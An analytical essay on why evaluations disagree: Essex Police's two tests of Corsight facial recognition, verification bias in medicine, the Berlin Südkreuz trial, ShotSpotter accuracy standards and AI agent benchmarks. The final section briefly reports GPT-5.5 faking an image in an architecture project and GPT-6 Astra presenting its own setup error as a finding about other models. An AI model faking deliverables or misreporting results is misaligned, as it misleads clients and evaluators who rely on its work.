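The laboratory reused the 2022 video from its earlier test of NEC's software instead of going to Essex. In that test, 401 volunteers mixed with real crowds on four days in central London and one in Cardiff, all bright and sunny. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge to log up to ten walks per person through the zone of recognition, for a total of 3,988.

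The organisers told volunteers to walk normally, without looking down at a phone as they approached the camera or bunching into one large group. Volunteers didn't have to look at the camera, and several wore sunhats or sunglasses. On the same day, the organisers also took a custody-style photograph of each volunteer indoors, in even light, facing the camera and without glasses. They retook any photograph that fell short of the police standard.

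The laboratory then ran Corsight's software over the recordings twice, once with the volunteers' photographs added to the list of custody images, to count hits and misses, and once without them, to count false alerts.

The Cambridge team tested the system live in February 2025, when 188 actors walked past marked police vans in Chelmsford, Essex, while the cameras were running. Essex Police describes the exercise as a broad replication of the laboratory's NEC test, intended to reproduce the conditions of a real deployment. The team measured sensitivity and the false positive rate at several thresholds and compared results by age, sex and ethnic group. They also looked at whether anything hiding part of a face was linked to the differences between groups.

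| | National Physical Laboratory | University of Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 401 actors, extras and police cadets | 188 actors |
| Place and time | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 | Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| How the software ran | On recorded video, afterwards | Live, from police vans |
| Sensitivity at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |

### Explanations that fail

Chance can't account for a gap of 39 percentage points. The 95% interval for the laboratory's figure is about 87.5% to 91%. The Cambridge interval is harder to work out because no whole number of people out of 188 gives 50.7%, so the researchers must have counted repeated walks or put only some of the actors on the watchlist. The smallest group that can give that figure is 67 people, 34 of whom the system flagged, and even then the interval would extend only from about 39% to 62%.

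The threshold doesn't explain the gap either. Both teams reported results at a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, and at 63 the software still found 83% of volunteers in the laboratory's test.

The laboratory's watchlist was far longer than the 2,000 or so names that Essex Police uses, but length barely affects sensitivity. If it made any difference, it made the laboratory's test slightly harder.

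Differences in the volunteers' age, sex and ethnicity can't explain the gap. At threshold 55, the laboratory's lowest result for any group was 86.5%, for white men, so no mix of its groups could bring the total near 51%.

A software update is unlikely to explain the whole gap. According to the force's timeline, the laboratory did its testing in May 2025, three months after the actors walked through Chelmsford, so Corsight could have updated its algorithm in between. But older versions of NEC's software differed from the one tested in 2022 by only about 17 points, and a few months of updates would hardly account for a gap more than twice that size.

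### Light, cameras and crowds

The laboratory's own results are the best evidence that conditions on the day matter. It used the same software version, threshold and photograph standard throughout, but sensitivity still varied by nine percentage points between days.

| Day in 2022 | Place | Passers-by per hour (estimate) | Volunteers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Oxford Street, London | 3,400 | 71 | 84.2% |
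| 14 July | Oxford Street, London | 4,400 | 60 | 91.0% |
| 16 July | Oxford Street, London | 4,800 | 89 | 85.4% |
| 28 July | Piccadilly Circus, London | 4,000 | 136 | 93.3% |
| 13 August | Queen Street, Cardiff | 1,600 | 45 | 91.2% |

The variation was statistically significant. More Black volunteers attended on 28 July than on the other dates, and the software's overall recognition rate was about three points higher for Black volunteers than for white volunteers. That gap can explain only a small part of the variation. Crowding doesn't explain the pattern either. The worst day had the second-thinnest crowd, and sensitivity on Oxford Street rose and then fell while the crowd grew steadily.

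Something about the light, the cameras or the people who came on each day therefore moved the result by several points, even though all the 2022 footage was shot in summer sunshine, with no rain or dusk. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that laboratory evaluations often ignore how software that does well in an airport could fail on a rainy street. That complaint only partly applies here, because the laboratory used real streets and real crowds, but in a narrow range of conditions.

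At noon in mid-February the sun stands about 25 degrees above the horizon in Essex, compared with about 60 degrees in mid-July. A low sun can shine straight into some faces and leave others in shadow. Under Essex Police's operating procedure, every face should be evenly lit, and strong sunlight from one direction should be avoided. By that standard, an overcast winter day might be better than a bright summer one. The season is therefore a plausible cause of the difference in results, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell which test it favoured.

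Camera position is at least as plausible an explanation. The procedure recommends placing cameras much lower than ordinary CCTV so that they capture faces nearly head-on. A typical camera can cover only three or four people side by side, and when the pavement narrows, people at the front hide those behind them. The laboratory's footage came from two cameras that together spanned the zone of recognition, while cameras on a van parked in Chelmsford may have had a worse view.

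The size of the face in the picture matters too. According to the procedure, facial recognition systems typically need at least 100 pixels between a person's eyes. The force's system compared live faces once they reached 50 pixels, a setting the force raised to 60 after August 2025. If that setting refers to the width of the face, a 50-pixel face has only about a quarter of the recommended pixels between the eyes. This does no harm if the person keeps walking towards the camera, because later images of her face are larger, but it causes a miss if she turns into a shop first.

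A live system also has to process video as fast as it arrives. If too many faces appear at once, the software may skip some of the video to catch up, and according to the procedure, this can lead to missed alerts. Software that works through a recording can take as long as it needs. The Cambridge result therefore reflects any alerts the vans missed in this way, while the laboratory's result probably doesn't.

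No one has measured how much each of these causes contributed to the gap. The laboratory's result on its worst day was still 33 percentage points above the Cambridge figure, so either conditions in Chelmsford were far worse than any in the 2022 footage, or several causes added up.

### The photographs

The laboratory test used photographs of nearly ideal quality. Essex Police's watchlists are less uniform, since they include pictures from families of missing people as well as custody images. The force has also had trouble keeping poor pictures out. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, it found that someone had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. Corsight's new filter should have stopped such images, but in August 2025 a picture of only 1.9 kilobytes got onto a watchlist and produced another false alert.

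This weakness would lower sensitivity in Chelmsford only if the actors' photographs were poor. Researchers who hire actors can photograph them properly, so poor photographs are a possible but not especially likely cause.

The August 2025 alerts also show a kind of error that a test with custody-style photographs can't reveal. On 26 August the system matched a passer-by to a side-on picture of a missing child with a score of 75.46, whereas no false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61. Poor image quality, the force's usual explanation, doesn't fit well because the picture was well above the recommended file size, according to the force's equality assessment. The angle was probably the problem, and a filter for small files wouldn't have excluded the picture.

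### Faces the software never compared

The two tests may also have counted different things. Suppose the software in Chelmsford flagged 89.3% of the listed people whose faces it captured clearly, the same rate as in the laboratory test. An overall sensitivity of 50.7% would then mean that it captured clear images of only 57% of all the listed people. The other 43% would have passed behind someone else, looked away or walked outside the zone.

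The laboratory defines a recognition opportunity as the period when a person moves through the zone facing the camera. It acknowledges that some people in a real crowd don't show their faces, by accident or on purpose, and says that its evaluation focused on faces the system processed. It did use the barcode log to count walks on which the software recorded no appearance as failures, but the instructions to the volunteers had already removed many of the reasons for failure.

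The Cambridge researchers were interested in occlusions, so hidden faces were probably common enough in their test to be worth recording. If they counted every actor who passed the van, their figure measures something broader than the laboratory's. *Predicting Success of Live Facial Recognition Operational Deployments* (2024) tries to estimate a separate probability, that of a wanted person nearby entering the zone at all. It simulates a crowd, taking account of where police put the van, the cameras' zone and the sign announcing the deployment.

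The force has one piece of street evidence on this. After the false alert in Southend, staff replayed the day's footage with the same watchlist at lower thresholds. The live system had raised five alerts, one of them false. At a threshold of 40, the software flagged the same five people and four more. Staff who compared the pictures thought the additional four were correctly matched, but couldn't be certain.

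If they were right, the live system had found four of eight people on the list, which is close to the Cambridge figure. It would also mean that the cameras had captured the other four but the software had scored them too low. In the laboratory's test, by contrast, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised sensitivity only from 89.3% to 95.4%.

But the four may have been lookalikes. At the laboratory's false positive rate for a threshold of 40, comparing 39,401 faces with a list of 1,322 names would produce about eight false alerts. False alerts in the street have generally been rarer than the laboratory's rates predict, and staff did look at the pictures. Even so, a sample of eight people from one afternoon is too small to choose between the two tests.

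Google ran into the problem of unseen cases when nurses in 11 Thai clinics used its software to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. On stored images, the software had found more cases of the disease than trained human graders. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months because they fell below its quality standard. Few clinics had a room that staff could darken for the photographs.

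That was an early version of the service, and later results were better. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a study of more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, in which the software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91% and its specificity 95%. The two findings are compatible because the share of images that software can grade is measured separately from its accuracy on the images it grades. A patient needs both to be high. The Essex tests may have combined these two measurements in different proportions.

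### Why only one test found a significant racial gap

Both teams found that the system recognised Black men best. The Cambridge team called the higher sensitivity for Black participants statistically significant and the laboratory did not. The two teams' figures differ less than these labels suggest, but the press and the force treated the labels as a disagreement.

| Test | Black | White | Gap | Significant? |
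|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, threshold 55 | 90.8% | 87.6% | 3.2 points | No (*p* = 0.23) |
| Laboratory, threshold 40 | 97.4% | 94.2% | 3.2 points | Yes (*p* = 0.043) |
| Cambridge, threshold 55 | not given by the force | not given by the force | about 10 points | Yes |

A *p*-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if the groups were really the same, and by convention a result below 0.05 counts as significant. The laboratory's *p*-values compare Black, white and Asian volunteers together. The gap between Black and white volunteers was 3.2 points at both thresholds, but the three-group comparison was significant only at 40. At that threshold the software recognised nearly everyone on nearly every walk, so results varied little from person to person and a small gap stood out. At 55 they varied more, and the laboratory's figures are compatible with anything from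 a one-point gap in favour of white people to a seven-point gap in favour of Black people. The non-significant result at 55 therefore means that the test couldn't tell a small gap from none.

The gap between Black and white actors could also be larger in Chelmsford because the system found only 51% of people there. When software finds about nine people in ten, no group's rate can be much more than ten points above the overall rate. If the Cambridge rates were 58% for Black actors and 48% for white actors, which would fit the overall figure, the system would have missed Black actors about a fifth less often than white actors. In the laboratory's test, it missed Black volunteers about a quarter less often than white volunteers. The two teams may therefore have found much the same disparity in misses.

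Both results need caution. The laboratory's gap is partly due to scheduling, since more Black volunteers came on the day with the highest sensitivity. The Cambridge result depends on how the researchers handled repeated walks. If each of the 188 actors had counted once, and a quarter of them were Black, a ten-point gap would not have been statistically significant. Reaching the usual threshold would have taken roughly 500 independent walks. Walks by the same person aren't independent, because a face that is hard for the software to recognise once will probably be hard to recognise again. The laboratory accounted for this by calculating a rate for each person and comparing those rates. If the Cambridge analysis treated every walk as separate, it overstated the certainty of its result.

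In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black. Nobody is wrongly accused in that case, but white offenders get away more often. The cameras were also more likely to identify men than women.

Essex Police's summary is too reassuring about false alerts. It says that neither study found evidence of the algorithm disproportionately misidentifying people. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, compared with a quarter of participants, and that the researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. Chance would produce four or more out of six about 4% of the time, which supports the researchers' view. The force's statement could still be true at a threshold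 of 55 if some of those errors happened at lower thresholds.

The laboratory's results point the same way. Only three volunteers set off false alerts at threshold 55, an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man, and three is too few to prove anything. At 50, the differences between groups were significant. Against the list of 180,000, 2.67% of walks by Black women produced a false alert, while no walks by white women or white men did. On a list of about 2,000 names, the rate for Black women would be roughly 0.03%, so the imbalance would affect very few people in Essex.

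### The pause and the restart

The force stopped using the system on 26 August 2025, but the public learned of it only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published an audit. The force has explained the pause in different ways. Its equality assessment says it paused to investigate three false alerts in nine days, and elsewhere lists the pause among its responses to the Cambridge findings. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly, for *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, that the reason was potential bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports the force's statement that public criticism of its earlier equality assessment did not directly cause the pause. The false alerts and the early Cambridge results could both have contributed.

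The force received the laboratory's report three months after the Cambridge one. By then Corsight had changed its software to reduce the disparity in sensitivity, and it told the force that it was working on further improvements, so neither test's published results necessarily apply to the software now in the vans.

The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises Essex public bodies on their use of data, gave the force the most useful advice it received. It told the force not to ignore either result and suggested bringing the laboratory and the Cambridge team together to work out why their results differed. The force says that it adopted the committee's recommendations and favoured neither report. Its public summary names the people it consulted but describes no joint explanation by the two teams. The summary also omits the figures of 89% and 51% and says that both studies showed the algorithm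 performing at a high level, which is generous given that in one of them the system missed about half of the actors on its watchlist.

Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, saw no case for setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional operational need. He also saw no case for going above 55, because police would miss dangerous offenders. The force could go down to 51, but he thought an extra 1.7 percentage points of identifications wasn't necessarily worth 0.23 points more false alarms.

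Both of Taylor's figures come from the laboratory's test, and the second applies to a watchlist of 180,000 images. On a list of 2,000, the extra false alarms would be about one for every 39,000 faces. The gain might also be larger than 1.7 points, because if half the listed people in Chelmsford scored below 55, many may have scored only just below it. The Cambridge team recommended a lower threshold, which it thought the force could adopt without creating false alerts. Whether 55 is the right setting for Essex therefore depends on which test better reflects conditions there, and the force chose 55 without determining that.

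The force also took reassurance from its own records, which showed no disparity between groups after an alert, a stop or an arrest. Those records can't show the disparity that the Cambridge team found, because it concerns people who set off no alert. The force had told the Data Ethics Committee in November 2025 that it couldn't determine whom the algorithm had missed, and it doesn't normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. Without either figure, it can't rule out that groups differ in their chances of setting off an alert, even if they are treated equally afterwards.

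Deployments resumed in April 2026 at threshold 55, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* covers the first 22. Cambridge's 51% is the safer figure for planning because the team tested the force's own vans on an Essex street. A commander who assumes 89% may also wrongly conclude from the lack of an alert that a wanted person wasn't there.

### An experiment that would settle it

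The easiest test needs no new volunteers. If the Cambridge team kept video from Chelmsford, the laboratory could run it through the version of Corsight's software it has already tested, with the same photographs and threshold. Essex Police normally deletes its camera footage within 31 days but allows exceptions. A result near 51% would point to the street, the cameras, the photographs or the way the actors walked. A result near 89% would point to the software version or to the vans failing to keep up with live video. Running the February 2025 version on the London footage would then show which of those two was responsible.

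If the video is gone, the two teams would have to repeat the test together. Volunteers would walk past Essex Police's own vans on several days in summer and winter, including dull days and late afternoons. The researchers would log every walk independently, as the laboratory did with its barcodes, and save the video to compare the live alerts with a replay.

The researchers should vary one thing at a time. They could put a fresh custody-style photograph of each volunteer on one watchlist and an older or poorer one on another, then run both watchlists against the same video. For each walk, they could choose at random whether the volunteer gets the laboratory's instructions or just walks to a shop on the other side of the van. The difference in results between the two groups of walks would measure how much the instructions matter.

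Every miss would then go into one of three groups: the volunteer never entered the zone, the software never got a usable view of the face, or it compared the face and gave it a score below 55. Police can fix the first two by moving the van or the cameras. Only a lower threshold, better photographs or better software would help with the third.

The test would need more people than either team used if it is also to show whether sensitivity differs by race. Researchers need nearly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap when sensitivity is around 50% and everyone walks past once. Repeated walks would reduce that number, but ten walks each would not cut it to a tenth. The Cambridge team had 188 people altogether, and the laboratory had 111 Black volunteers and 168 white ones.

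## Who decides which alerts were right, and who counts the misses?

The testers in London and Chelmsford knew who had walked past the cameras, so they could tell for every walk whether the software was right. On an ordinary deployment, police can only check this afterwards, and only for people who set off an alert. The result then depends on how they decide whether an alert was correct.

South Wales Police relied on its operators' judgement of whether an alert was correct, while the London reviewers required an identity check. A third analyst could exclude alerts for people officers never identified. All three could report different precision figures for the same alerts.

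### Misses that nobody looks for

Medical researchers call it verification bias when a patient's test result affects whether she gets the reference test. Suppose 10,000 people take a blood test for a cancer that 1,000 of them have. Doctors do a biopsy, the reference test, on all 1,500 people who test positive but on only a tenth of the 8,500 who test negative, because biopsies are unpleasant and most of these people are well.

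| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, biopsy | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Negative, biopsy | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Negative, no biopsy | 360 (nobody knows) | 7,290 (nobody knows) | 7,650 |

A researcher who counts only the patients who had a biopsy finds 640 cancers, 600 of which the blood test caught, and reports a sensitivity of 94%. The true sensitivity is 60%, because the test also missed 360 cancers in patients who had no biopsy. The researcher also underestimates specificity, at 47% (810 of 1,710) instead of 90%, because the count leaves out most of the healthy people whom the test correctly cleared. The researcher's figure for precision, 40%, is correct because everyone who tested positive had a biopsy.

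Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It takes the share of cancers among the negative patients who did have a biopsy and applies it to all the negative patients:

sensitivity = (precision × share testing positive) ÷ (precision × share testing positive + share of checked negatives who are ill × share testing negative)

Here 15% of people test positive and precision is 40%, so 6% of all people have cancer and test positive. The other 85% test negative, and 4.7% of the 850 negative patients who had a biopsy had cancer, so about 4% of all people have cancer but test negative. In total, 10% of people have cancer, and the true sensitivity is 6% divided by 10%, or 60%.

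The correction assumes that the choice of whom to check depends only on the test result and other recorded facts, such as age, and not on the illness itself. Doctors often break this assumption. If they had picked the 850 because those patients had worrying symptoms, they might have found 120 cancers instead of 40. The formula would then estimate 1,200 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 33%, which is far too low.

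Police using live facial recognition can't apply the correction, because they only check people who set off an alert. They would also need to identify a random sample of the passers-by who don't. At London's estimated base rate of 1 in 1,400 and a sensitivity of 89%, officers would have to check about 13,000 of them to find one miss.

### Confirmed and unconfirmed alerts

The Metropolitan Police's log for 2026 sorts alerts into four categories. An alert is true or false depending on whether the force thinks the software matched the right person. It is confirmed if officers spoke to the person and established who they were, and unconfirmed if the force judged it by comparing the pictures.

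Between 6 January and 16 October the Metropolitan Police listed 2,801 true confirmed alerts, 49 true unconfirmed, 17 false confirmed and no false unconfirmed. The 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray counted in the earlier London trials can be classified the same way. Eight were true confirmed, four true unconfirmed (the people who got away), 14 false confirmed and 16 false unconfirmed (the pairs that operators rejected). The table shows how precision depends on what an analyst does with the unconfirmed alerts.

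| | Unconfirmed all right | Unconfirmed all wrong | Unconfirmed left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| London trials, 2018–19 (42 alerts) | 67% | 19% | 36% |
| Wood Green, 18 March 2026 (22 alerts) | 91% | 86% | 90% |
| All London deployments, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 99.4% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

Accepting the operators' judgement on every unconfirmed alert in the trials gives another figure, 29%. In 2026 the choice of how to count unconfirmed alerts hardly matters because officers confirmed nearly every alert.

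Anyone who leaves out unconfirmed alerts assumes that they resemble the confirmed ones. Begg and Greenes made a similar assumption about their unchecked patients. If the 49 unconfirmed alerts in London resemble the confirmed ones, probably none of them was wrong. But they may be more accurate, because people who slip away from officers may be more likely to be wanted than people who stop, or less accurate, because officers may put less effort into chasing a doubtful match.

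The log also has six rows where the categories don't add up to the number of alerts, and 13 alerts have no category. Seven of these come from Bromley on 29 September, where the force recorded four arrests, so somebody probably forgot to fill in the columns. Even if all 13 were false, precision would still be about 99%.

The zero for false unconfirmed alerts is harder to interpret. Operators in the trials rejected 16 of 42 alerts on sight, yet in 2026 they apparently rejected none of almost 2,900. Better software may have left them nothing to reject, or the force may have put such alerts in the confirmed column. Operators may also have discarded some bad matches before anyone counted them. There's no evidence that they did, but counting a hundred such alerts would raise the false positive rate from about 1 in 270,000 faces to 1 in 39,000, while lowering precision only from 99.4% to 96%.

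In the trials, leaving out the 16 rejected pairs would have raised the confirmed share from 19% to 31%. The higher figure would fairly measure what officers on the street receive, but it would hide many of the software's errors. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) defines the false alert rate to include both "false" and "confirmed false" alerts, so an alert that an operator rejects still counts.

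### Seeded tests and the Berlin trial

The College also tells forces that they can measure sensitivity only by seeding, for example with a blue list of officers or staff.

Seeding takes more work than it may seem to. If 20 officers each walk past a van once and 18 set off an alert, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to three points either side takes roughly 420 independent walks. Someone also has to log every walk by a method that doesn't rely on the software.

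In the German federal police's year-long trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, the volunteers with transmitters were regular users of the station, and the police did not tell them how to walk. The watchlist held good photographs of them for the first six months and poorer images from the station's own cameras for the next six. Most of the figures appear in the Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), which contains the government's answers to questions from members of the Left party.

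Staff checked the results by hand, usually on at least seven days a month. On those days, they counted 767 misses and 4,397 false matches among about 930,000 people in the first half, and 567 misses and 6,760 false matches among about 2 million in the second. Checking only some days doesn't cause verification bias as long as staff choose the days without regard to what the software flagged.

The design also had a smaller flaw. A volunteer who left the transmitter at home could still produce a correct match, but not a recorded miss. The government couldn't say how many correct matches involved people without transmitters, because it had deleted the data needed to find out. If those matches were included in the hit rate, they can only have raised it.

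The official hit rate for the first phase was 76.7%, and the official false match rate was 0.67%. The counts from the checked days give a false match rate of only 0.47%, and the government did not explain the difference. In December 2017, the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, gave interim results, saying that the cameras had spotted volunteers more than 70% of the time and wrongly flagged people less than 1% of the time (*Germany extends facial recognition test at rail station*, 2017). His successor, Horst Seehofer, announced that the system had proved itself and was ready for wide use, according to DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019).

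The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, called the results unconvincing and accused the police of deliberately making them look better. The Left party's members, who quoted the club in their questions, pointed out that the 76.7% was for an "overall system" that pooled the matches of all three suppliers' products. Individually, the products had an average hit rate of 68.5%.

The objection is sound, though it doesn't show that anyone faked the data. The pooled figure correctly describes three products running together, which costs more than running one and combines their false matches. A reader who took 76.7% for the performance of one product would have been misled. Pooling also helped surprisingly little. If the three products had missed people independently, together they would have caught about 97% of the volunteers. They evidently tended to miss the same people, probably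 because of the light or the angle of the face.

How the products are combined affects the false match rate more than the hit rate. In the second phase, counting a match from any one product gave a hit rate above 80% and a false match rate of 0.34%. Requiring all three to agree cut the false match rate to 0.00018% and the hit rate to about two-thirds. An earlier German field test, described in EUCPN's *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool*, reported the two rates together: more than 60% recognition at 0.1% false acceptance. Reporting them as a pair is clearer.

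The test cameras captured about 26,000 people a day. A false match rate of 0.67% would produce about 170 false matches a day. The government expected officers to spot these by comparing the pictures, but the trial didn't test whether they could.

### Gunshots and rival standards

Facial recognition alerts are easier to check than gunfire alerts, because a stopped person can usually prove who he is, while gunfire may leave no evidence. ShotSpotter, a system that many American cities have bought, uses microphones to detect and locate loud bangs. An employee of its maker, SoundThinking, listens to each recording and decides, normally within a minute, whether to alert police.

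SoundThinking says its ShotSpotter system is 97% accurate. That figure comes from an audit the company commissioned, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which found 97.63% accuracy over 270,367 alerts in 2022. The calculation relies on police customers to report errors, and SoundThinking decides whether each report is valid. An alert that nobody reports counts as correct.

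Most of the 2.37% error rate came from missed or wrongly located shots. Only 0.36% of alerts drew a customer report that there had been no gunfire. The company calls this its false positive rate, but the denominator is alerts, so it is one minus precision. The precision is therefore 99.6%, which is the figure to compare with the critics'.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) used a much stricter standard. It covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, of which 4,556 led to a report of a crime that probably involved a gun. The summary gives this as 9.1% in a sentence about the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome, but it is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The lower figure includes 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome, as if officers had found nothing.

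The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* counted a gunshot alert as confirmed if police had physical evidence, video, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. By that standard, 8% to 20% of alerts were confirmed in the months sampled. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122, called 47 unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and couldn't settle 771. Precision that month was 13% if the unsettled alerts were all wrong, 95% if they were all right and 72% if they are left out.

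| Standard | An alert counts as right if | Share right | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundThinking, all customers, 2022 | no customer reported a false alert that the company accepted | 99.6% | too high |
| Pittsburgh, 2018–2023 | police closed it with a result such as an arrest, a report or "no report needed" | 63% | probably too high |
| New York, June 2023 | police had evidence or a witness | 13% | too low |
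| Chicago, 2020–2021 | police reported a crime that probably involved a gun | 9.1% | too low |

The company's standard is too generous because officers who find an empty street can't tell whether there was a shot, so they have no error to report. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) tested whether customers who rarely complain distort the result. Accuracy stayed above 96% in every year after the 10% of customers with the lowest reporting rates were removed. But this test compares customers with one another, so it can't detect errors that all of them fail to report. New York police called 5% of the June 2023 alerts unfounded, about 14 times the rate in the company's national figures.

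The standards in Chicago and New York err mainly in the other direction. SoundThinking points out in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that a gunman may pick up his casings, witnesses may leave and officers may arrive late, so an alert without evidence isn't necessarily false. Chicago's inspector general concluded only that alerts rarely produce documented evidence of a gun crime, and did not call the rest false. Some critics have gone further. A University of Michigan briefing (2026) described ShotSpotter as adding to "false positive" reports and cited a finding that 89% of Chicago alerts led to no gun-related crime.

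Both standards can also count a false alert as correct. Chicago counted illegal gun possession, but finding a gun near an alert doesn't show that anyone fired it. A 911 caller in New York may have heard the same firecracker as the microphones. These errors are probably much rarer than real shots that left no trace.

SoundThinking also argues that an alert, with its recording and timestamp, is evidence of gunfire. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this incorporation bias, because the test becomes part of the standard used to judge it. If the recording counts as proof of a shot, every alert counts as correct unless someone disproves it. The same problem affects the audit's opening claim that 88% of gunfire goes unreported, which comes from a 2016 study by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac comparing 911 calls in Washington, DC, with ShotSpotter data. Any false alert in those data would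 look like an unreported shooting.

New York's contract contained a similar mistake. It required the system to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire, but measured this by dividing all published alerts, including false ones, by published alerts plus known misses. In Manhattan in February 2022 there were 105 alerts and 30 known misses, a score of 78%. In the months auditors sampled, at most 20% of alerts were confirmed shootings. At that rate, the system detected 21 of 51 confirmed shootings in Manhattan that February, or 41%. Another 105 false alerts would have raised the contract score to 88%. Even the 41% may be too high, because police learn of a missed shot only if someone calls or an officer comes across it.

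Later reviews haven't settled the matter. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) called 63% of alerts "productive", but most of those ended with "no report needed". Of all alerts, 16% led to a report and under 1% to an arrest. The auditors applied the same test to residents' 911 calls about gunfire, and 14% led to a report. So officers often find nothing after a human report too, though residents can also mistake fireworks for shots. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2025) couldn't judge accuracy because the city's data didn't show whether officers had confirmed the gunfire.

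Resolving the dispute requires knowing how often officers find evidence after a real shooting, which none of these audits measured. If they find it half the time, New York's 13% implies that about 26% of alerts were real gunfire. For 99.6% to be real, they would have to find it only about one time in eight.

A seeded test could measure both missed gunfire and false alerts. Testers would safely fire guns and set off fireworks at recorded times and places, then count the alerts. Patrols could also search the sites without knowing which had been gunfire, which would show how often officers find casings that are there. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) and *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) both criticise the company for promoting its accuracy figures without adequate testing.

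## Do the same causes explain conflicting reports on AI agents and driverless cars?

The maker of ShotSpotter and its critics disagree about how to check an alert, but they agree that a gun either went off or didn't. No fact like that settles whether an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, has done well at designing a ring or writing a research report. Reports on agents still conflict for mostly the same reasons as the police figures. Testers choose different tasks, set up the system differently, use different graders or set different pass marks.

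### Freelance projects and Epoch's own work

On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of paid freelance projects. Eight days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any of the tasks it had supplied.

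The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how testers ran the index in July 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of Epoch's test.

| | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 projects, such as 3D design, video, architecture and data analysis | 11 tasks in five areas, such as graphic design and research design |
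| What the agent gets | The client's brief and files, over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours | About the context a new employee would get, a workspace and a Google account |
| Attempts | A second agent criticises the work, and the first revises it until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out | One attempt, with no human help |
| Pass mark | At least as good as the work of the professional whom the client paid | Every item on the list that Epoch would use to judge an employee |

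Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap. Fable 5.2 passed 99 of the 240 projects (41.3%). If it had the same chance of passing each of 11 Epoch tasks, it would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time.

The pass mark explains much more. In the November round, Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the items on Epoch's lists, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. A model can meet most items on average and still pass no tasks. For example, a model with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of a task's ten items would meet all ten only 14% of the time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counted a score of 65% as a failed task because Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee.

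In Hong's results, two Claude models met a lower standard when analysing a data centre, reaching the level of a contractor but not an employee. The Remote Labor Index compares agents with freelancers, so its standard is probably closer to the contractor level.

The tasks also differ, which medical researchers would call a spectrum effect. In October, agents did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

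Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Removing work that agents can already do keeps the test hard, but it means the lack of any passes on the remaining tasks understates how much of Epoch's work an agent could take over.

Differences in how the agents were set up may account for some of the gap. The Center for AI Safety found that agents are too optimistic about their own work and that adding a critic improved the results. Hong found that models working without a critic tended to rely on their first attempts. Running Epoch's tasks with a critic would show how much difference a critic makes.

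### When the grader is another AI

People graded the work in both of these tests, but changing the grader can produce a conflict just as large. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens the AI's work and the professional's and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The developers tuned the judge on older models until its overall pass rate matched the human graders' 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

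| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | not given |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for following progress. But a reader who compared its scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with the human score for Fable 5 would conclude that Fable 5 was the worst of the three. The judge struggles to operate the professional programs a client would use to inspect the work. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

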